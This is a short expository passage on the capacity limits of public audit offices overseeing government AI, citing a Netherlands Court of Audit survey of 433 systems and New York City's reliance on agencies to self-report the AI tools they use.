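Capacity is another limit. In a survey for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, including 167 experimental ones. At three a year, the Court would need 144 years to examine them all. It can concentrate on the riskiest systems, but it depends partly on agencies' disclosures to identify them. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems and had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. They had published only 5%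 of the 433 systems in the national register.

New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and the state comptroller criticised it for this in August 2026, according to City & State (2026). The city answered that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but an audit office still cannot use it to select a tool for audit if the agency has left that tool off.
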